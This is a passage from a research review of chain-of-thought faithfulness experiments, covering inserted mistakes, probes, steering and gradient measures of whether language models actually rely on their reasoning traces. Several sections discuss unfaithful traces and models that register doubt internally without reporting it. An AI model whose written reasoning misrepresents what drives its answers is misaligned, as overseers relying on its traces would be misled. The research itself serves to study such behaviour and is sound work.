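Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, kept to school word problems and varied the change and the model. They gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it, then repeated this with an altered version. They made five kinds of change:

- **Wrong result:** 9 × 4 = 36 becomes 9 × 4 = 15.
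- **Changed unit:** 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds, which is correct but in a different unit.
- **False authority:** the right equation stays, followed by a claim that the problem's author thinks the result is something else.
- **Skipped steps:** the solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is".
- **Extra steps:** the solution is correct but full of irrelevant remarks.

The table gives the accuracy lost by five of the models, in percentage points, and the average loss for all 13. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

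| Change | Ministral 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Large | GPT 5.2 | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 58 | 56 | 35 | 8 | 7 | 18.0 |
| Changed unit | 33 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8.6 |
| False authority | 7 | 7 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Skipped steps | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Extra steps | 6 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract says changed units cause a loss of 20% to 30% even in the largest models, but its detailed results show losses of only 1 to 8 points for these models. Some of the problems also don't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds may not be wrong.

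The kind of change clearly matters in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's results, while Jia and Mu attributed less than 1% of the explained deviance to it. Much of the conflict comes from what each pair compared. Jia and Mu's regression distinguishes only numerical mistakes from false statements. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal include changes that leave the solution correct, and they use a single set of problems, so the difficulty of the questions can't account for differences between the kinds of change. Of the two mistakes in their list, a false claim about the author's opinion leaves the right result in the text to copy, whereas a wrong result replaces it.

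The effect of model size could support Jia and Mu, since school problems are easier for larger models, but the difference in difficulty is probably too small to explain it. With a correct beginning, Gemma 3 4B finished 95% of the problems correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 97%. After a wrong result, Gemma's accuracy fell by 56 points and Gemini's did not fall. The correct beginning may have hidden some of the difference in difficulty. The effect may instead arise because larger models catch more mistakes. In one case, Gemini wrote that $89 was a typo for $33 and corrected it.

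On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had an error propagation rate of 12.4% after numerical mistakes in Jia and Mu's experiment, but lost 35 points of accuracy in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's. The model and the set of problems were the same, so the procedure must explain most of the difference. Jia and Mu used only problems that Llama had already solved, and many of the mistakes they inserted changed only a sign. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used solutions from the dataset and put the mistake at the end, where the next step was likely to use it.

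Some of the lost accuracy has causes other than error propagation. In one problem, someone does 30 squats and adds 5 each day, and the altered text included the statement that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use the 4. It reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew by 5, and answered 60 instead of 45. Jia and Mu's basic rule would count any such wrong answer as propagation.

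### Following a number without needing it

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) damaged the traces of eight open reasoning models on school word problems in 11 languages. In one test, they deleted a third of the trace. In the other, they changed a number in its last sentence. They then had the model answer from the damaged trace and recorded how often it gave the inserted number.

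In English, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave the inserted number 56% of the time. The rate fell to 26% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 12% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Larger models also depended less on the last third of the trace and more on the earlier parts. The team suggests that larger models may have memorised some answers, or may be able to do more of the reasoning internally and so recover from damage to the text.

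These results partly agree with Jia and Mu's, since the problems are easier for larger models. But in Thai, the rate barely changed with model size (59%, 62% and 61%). The published results imply that the largest of the three models normally solved about 96% of the English problems and nearly 90% of the Thai ones. It was therefore almost as accurate in Thai, but gave the inserted number five times as often. Memorisation might explain part of this, because the English problems are the originals and have been public for longest.

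In Thai, deleting the last third of the trace lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 22 points, while changing one number in the last sentence lowered it by 67. So in many cases the model could have reached the right answer without the end of the trace, but followed the wrong number when it was there. Garcia found similar copying from a closing line. A high rate of error propagation shows that the text influenced the answer, but the model may not have needed that text to solve the problem.

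Qwen3-32B showed the reverse pattern. In English, deleting the last third of the trace lowered its score by 76 points, while changing the last number lowered it by only 22, and the model gave the inserted number only 2% of the time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the answers, but then it shouldn't have needed the end of the trace, so the 76-point drop is hard to explain. It more likely found the right result elsewhere in the last third and used that instead of the altered number. The model would seem to make little use of its trace if judged only by the inserted mistake.

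### Questions the model gets wrong

All of Jia and Mu's rates come from questions that the model first answered correctly. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) also covers wrong answers. Its 1,303 traces come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, where people read each trace and labelled it faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 233 (69%) ended in a wrong answer.

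They tested whether several automatic measures agreed with these labels. One measure removes each step in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes:

score = average over all steps of |P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | trace without the step)|

A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. To test this, Angdembay and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen faithful trace outscored a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The result was 0.349, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so unfaithful traces tended to score higher. The measure did worst on right answers (0.333) and was no better than guessing on wrong answers (0.470).

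*FaithCoT-Bench* explains that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its trace gets a low score. A model that has written a justification for a given answer can't recover that answer as easily. This supports the view that a model can recover from a missing step and still be using its trace. It also counts against the direct reading of such tests, which the paper itself adopts.

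No automatic measure did detectably better than guessing on wrong answers, though the samples were too small to exclude a modest effect. A language model that read the traces did better, but its score also fell, from 0.830 on right answers to 0.679 on wrong ones. The labels are also limited because the annotators could judge only the text. They probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have influenced what they called unfaithful.

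Angdembay and colleagues mostly tested measures other than inserted mistakes, so their results don't directly contradict the gradient. But they do make it risky to assume that the gradient holds for questions a model gets wrong. Jia and Mu discarded the questions that Gemma got wrong, which were 13.5% of GSM8K and 42% of BBH. Their rates for hard reasoning therefore come from the easier part of BBH, and the effect of adding a mistake to a trace that was already going wrong remains unmeasured.

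## Whether internal activity shows what a silent recovery is

When a model answers 6 without mentioning the 46 in its trace, it may have worked out the answer from the question without using that line. Or it may have read the line, rejected it and silently replaced the number with the right one. Both processes can produce identical text, so researchers have looked for the difference inside the network.

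### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-9B, the list has 3,584 numbers at each of 42 layers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists to predict something about the run, such as whether the answer will be wrong. The usual kind is a weighted sum:

predicted chance of a wrong answer = σ(w · h + b)

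Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to labelled examples. If the probe then predicts the labels of new examples well, the activations contain information about the label.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher picks a direction d, often the probe's own weights, and adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

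new h = h + α × d

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If the model uses the information along d when accepting or rejecting the 46, pushing along d should change what it does with the 46.

### Probes for the three outcomes

Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's activations just before, at and just after the inserted mistake. The best probe sorted cases into error propagation, explicit correction and silent recovery with about 75% accuracy. That was only about 8 points better than always choosing silent recovery, which made up 67% of the sample. On a sample with more realistic proportions, the probes beat always choosing the most common label by 13 to 29 points.

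The same kind of probe had originally scored 99.9%, when Jia and Mu labelled the continuations by simple rules that counted words such as "wait" or "actually" as signs of explicit correction. Some of the inserted statements contained such words themselves, so the label partly depended on which kind of mistake the team had inserted. A probe could therefore predict the label just by detecting the kind of mistake. When a language model relabelled the unclear cases, accuracy with the same activations fell to 75.0%.

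The new labels aren't fully reliable either. On 198 cases that a person had labelled, a probe for silent recovery was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always choosing "silent". The probe beat that baseline by 21 points on MMLU, but was no better on GSM8K and 6 points worse on BBH.

A more basic problem is that the labels describe only the text. A silent recovery gets the same label whether Gemma rejected the mistake or never used the line, so even a perfect probe for these labels couldn't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need examples where they already know which one happened. Runs with the question hidden, like those of Phan and colleagues, could supply recoveries that must have drawn on the trace.

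### Steering, and why a readable signal need not be a cause

Jia and Mu then tried to change the outcome by adding the direction from a layer 21 probe for error propagation, at strengths from −10 to 10, using 66 examples of each outcome. In 726 runs on silent recoveries, the model never switched to a wrong answer. In 726 runs on propagated errors, 682 answers stayed wrong, the same share as without steering. Random directions had just as little effect.

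Combining eight directions worked slightly better. At the strongest setting, 14 of 57 propagated errors (24.6%) changed, but at most 8.3% of silent recoveries changed at any setting. Jia and Mu conclude that the directions are readouts rather than controls.

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compare such a signal to a thermometer, which shows a fever but can't cure it. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own trace on a competition problem would end in a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a wrong trace a higher error score than a correct one about 95% of the time. In four other models tested on new problems, it did so 72% to 85% of the time. Yet Qwen rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on correct ones. This supports Theron's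 suggestion that a model may register doubt internally without showing it in its stated confidence.

However, the signal may predict errors more than it detects them. A probe on the first step alone still gave a wrong trace a higher error score than a correct one about 79% of the time, often before the trace contained any error. Problem difficulty could explain part of this, but wrong traces also scored higher than correct ones on the same problem in all four models checked, though only slightly in one.

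Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to improve the answers, without much success. Removing the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Blending in activations from a correct trace in equal parts reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. Their evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The blend turned the output into nonsense, which mainly shows that it disrupted the model. And when the team had the model try again only after wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one point. Even perfect error detection would hardly have helped these models, so the failure to improve their answers doesn't show that they make no use of the signal.

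A similar doubt applies to Jia and Mu's result. Their direction had a length of 1, so the vector they added had a length of only 10 even at full strength. *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical length of activations in another open model in the hundreds or thousands. If Gemma's activations are of a similar size, the added vector may have been too small to change anything.

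Phan and colleagues had more success with steering. For 1,000 school problems, they paired a normal run with one where an inserted mistake had spoiled the trace but the reply was still right. They averaged the activations over each reply and called the difference between the two averages a critique vector. Adding it made reasoning models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. The top words the vector made more likely included "wrongly" and "Actually" for one model and "Wait" and "however" for another.

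This is the best steering evidence that silent recovery can involve detecting the mistake. It isn't conclusive, because the same vector might arise if the model solved the problem from scratch in its reply and only then detected a conflict with its trace. The mechanism also seems to respond mainly to inserted mistakes. When the DeepSeek-R1 models made their own mistakes in GSM8K traces, the reply was right in only about 7% to 11% of cases.

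### How much a mistake weakens the right answer

A mistake may make a model less sure of its answer without changing the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested the models on GSM8K, chains of logical rules about invented creatures (PrOntoQA) and a bracket-matching task.

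They changed one step of a correct trace, for instance from 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, or from "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". They discarded versions that differed by more than two tokens in length or that the model found much less probable than the original. Then they deleted everything after the changed step and looked at the scores the network gave to each possible first token of the answer:

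margin = (best score for a right answer − best score for any other token) ÷ S

S is the typical spread of the model's scores, which makes different models comparable. The final measure is the percentage of the margin that the model loses:

loss = 100 × (margin with intact trace − margin with altered trace) ÷ |margin with intact trace|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A loss above 100% means that a wrong token now scores higher than the right one, and a negative loss means that the mistake widened the margin. The table gives the average loss and the step where a mistake caused the largest loss.

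| Model | GSM8K: loss | Most influential step | PrOntoQA: loss | Most influential step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 6 of 8 | 20.6 | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 5 of 8 | 84.3 | 16 of 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | 6 of 8 | −52.5 | 11 of 16 |

Gemma-2-9B silently recovered from nearly all the GSM8K mistakes in Jia and Mu's study, but in this experiment a mistake on the same kind of problem reduced its margin by more than half on average. So the steps may well have influenced Gemma even though its answers were usually still correct. Some of the reduction could come from missing steps, because the intact trace was complete and the altered one stopped at the mistake. A better baseline would be the intact trace cut off after the correct version of the same step.

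Ye and colleagues call the most influential step the reasoning horizon. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and argue that later steps have little influence or do harm. In their detailed results, its position varies more widely, from step 5 of 8 (63%) to the last step, in which case there is no fall-off in influence.

Jia and Mu found the opposite trend, with early mistakes propagating more than late ones. The procedures probably explain the difference. Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, so an early mistake could affect many later steps. Ye and colleagues checked the answer immediately, when copying the latest number may be easiest for the model, much as Garcia's models copied a closing line. Where the influence of mistakes declines therefore seems to depend on how much more the model is allowed to write.

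Ye and colleagues also give an example of information that a network contains but apparently doesn't use. In the bracket task, a probe on Gemma's activations correctly identified the number of open brackets 82% of the time, but Gemma got none of the problems right. However, each step of the trace includes the number of open brackets, so the probe may only have picked up the number the network had just read, which weakens the example.

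### Measuring influence without inserting a mistake

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* estimates how much an answer depends on the trace without changing the text. It uses gradients, which give the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The network first turns each token t into a list of numbers, eₜ. The paper calculates how quickly the loss L, which grows as the model's answer becomes less probable, would change if those numbers changed:

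gₜ = ‖∂L/∂eₜ‖

It then adds up these sensitivities over different parts of the text:

direct effect = sum of g over the question ÷ sum of g over question, trace and answer

necessity = sum of g over the trace ÷ sum of g over question, trace and answer

If the sums are 2 for the question, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer, the direct effect is 0.2 and the necessity is 0.7. A high direct effect suggests that the model goes directly from the question to the answer, while a high necessity suggests that the answer depends on the trace.

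The paper compares these measures with an approach that blocks the network's access to part of the text while it produces the answer. Blocking the question should reveal the direct effect, and blocking the trace should reveal its necessity. In both cases, the size of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL direct effect = D(answer given question and trace ‖ answer given trace)

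KL necessity = D(answer given question and trace ‖ answer given question)

To check the measures, the paper used science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Language models judged that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the gradient measures, but it scored as less faithful on KL necessity. In a model that was nearly certain of its answers, KL direct effect rose and fell with the little uncertainty that remained, so it partly measured confidence rather than reliance on the question.

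Comparing two models gives only weak evidence for choosing a measure, because a measure that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time. Admitting to using a hint is also different from needing the trace, so KL necessity may not have been wrong.

The paper's training experiments provide better support. A small model learned arithmetic with hints, and the team changed the hint in either the question or the trace to see which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the copy in the question came to dominate. With a method that let only the trace's tokens directly shape the updates, the copy in the trace kept at least about as much influence as the copy in the question. The gradient measures shifted in the same direction.

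The gradient measures add up sensitivity over all tokens, so a long trace may score higher than a short one just because it has more tokens. The paper treats these measures as diagnostics, not as definitive causal tests.

Measurements of internal activity are useful for studying silent recoveries mainly because they can show how sensitive the answer is to the 36 in an unaltered trace. After an experimenter has changed the 36 to 46, low sensitivity would again be ambiguous, because a network that has firmly rejected the 46 may be as insensitive to it as one that never used the line.

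### When the test changes the mechanism

All tests that insert a mistake assume that the model treats the altered line as it would have treated the original. Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, found evidence against this. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add two three-digit numbers, and put its traces into a standard form. For 111 + 435, the main steps are

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

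In 256 such traces, they changed the second copy of the first result, here from 511 to 611. The model's next number followed the change (611 + 30 = 641) only 21.1% of the time, and was mostly the original 541. The direct reading is that the model used the second copy in about a fifth of cases.

They then repeated the test while controlling the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. When they forced the network to use attention patterns from 20 other, unaltered additions on the altered traces, it followed the change 73.3% of the time. With patterns from 20 altered additions, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so forcing a pattern on the network can't by itself explain the increase. The network probably draws on this number normally but shifts its attention elsewhere when something looks wrong.

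Another experiment left the text unchanged and swapped in activations from an altered trace, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the change when the swap was in layers 5 to 19, but not in earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the number and that the answer is largely settled by the time the late layers run.

The objection applies to probing tools as well as to edited text. Steering, swapping activations and freezing attention can all put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. A backup route may take over, which makes an important step look unimportant, or a normally idle route may start to affect the answer. In the attention experiment, at the step that copies the final sum, the model followed the change less often under both kinds of forced pattern than with no forcing, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the forcing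 itself did some damage.

### Checking one intervention against another

The best reply is that several interventions with different side effects support the same conclusion. The 511 appears twice in the trace. When Kang and colleagues changed only the first copy, the model followed the change 9.4% of the time, but when they changed both, it always followed the change. This test doesn't interfere with the network, so it can't share the faults of forced attention, yet it also indicates that the model normally relies on the number.

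Kang and colleagues also subtracted a direction that earlier research had linked to backtracking, which they took to represent doubt. The model then followed the change to the second copy 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and random directions made no meaningful difference. They call this result inconclusive because the altered numbers didn't, on average, produce more activity along that direction. Still, the possibility that an intervention exaggerates the model's reliance on the number is a good reason to distrust any single result, but it would be a strange coincidence if changing both copies, forcing attention, swapping middle layers and subtracting this direction all did so.

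When both copies were changed, the model wrote 641 every time, even though the line 111 + 400 = 611 is plainly wrong. At that point, it was apparently reacting to the mismatch between the two copies and not to the bad arithmetic. Yee and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 failed much more often when the wrong value appeared twice.

In these additions, the two explanations of silent recovery are compatible. The network seems to detect the mismatch, treat the altered line as a sign of an error, and then compute 541 without that line, probably from the original numbers.

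When the team let the model keep writing, it sometimes compensated for an error without mentioning it. For 252 + 175, the model continued an altered trace with 252 + 500 − 325 and reached the right answer, 427. The 325 exactly cancels the error introduced by the 500, so the model must have taken the 500 into account. Two people read 60 continuations and found this kind of added step in 10% of them. The model corrected the mistake openly in 73.3%, and in another 13.3% it carried the error through its working and then simply gave the right sum.

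Tests on easy additions in a fixed format can't show what happens in other silent recoveries. If a model has the answer to a school problem from the start, it might never use the altered line. But researchers could run the same combination of tests on those problems, first changing every copy of a number, then changing only one copy and checking whether attention moves away from it.

### Signs of detection without a report

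A simpler possible sign of detection is the model's uncertainty about each token it writes, which researchers can measure without the network's activations. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Language Models Fail* to study wrong answers in 23 combinations of models and question sets. In 14 of them, uncertainty early in the trace predicted failure better than uncertainty over the whole trace. They call this committed failure because the model seems to settle on a wrong path early. In the other nine, which they call persistent uncertainty, uncertainty over the whole trace generally predicted failure at least as well.

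They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but they had classed a case as committed because early uncertainty predicted better, so 14 of the successes were guaranteed. The study doesn't cover recoveries. Its method could still be useful for studying them if uncertainty rose after an inserted mistake and fell once the right number was back in the text.

Such measures have been compared with human hesitation before. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) compared how improbable ungrammatical text was under language models, including GPT-2, with how much it slowed human readers. The models underpredicted the slowing by about 95 to 126 milliseconds on average. For silent recoveries, the improbability of the 46 would reveal little, since a number can be unexpected without the model doing anything about it, so the change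 would have to show up in what the model does next.

When people slow down after an error, psychologists can treat the slowing as an imperfect sign that they detected it, even if they don't report it. A shift of attention away from the wrong number might be a similar sign in a model, if it occurred in silent recoveries and not after unexpected steps that were correct.
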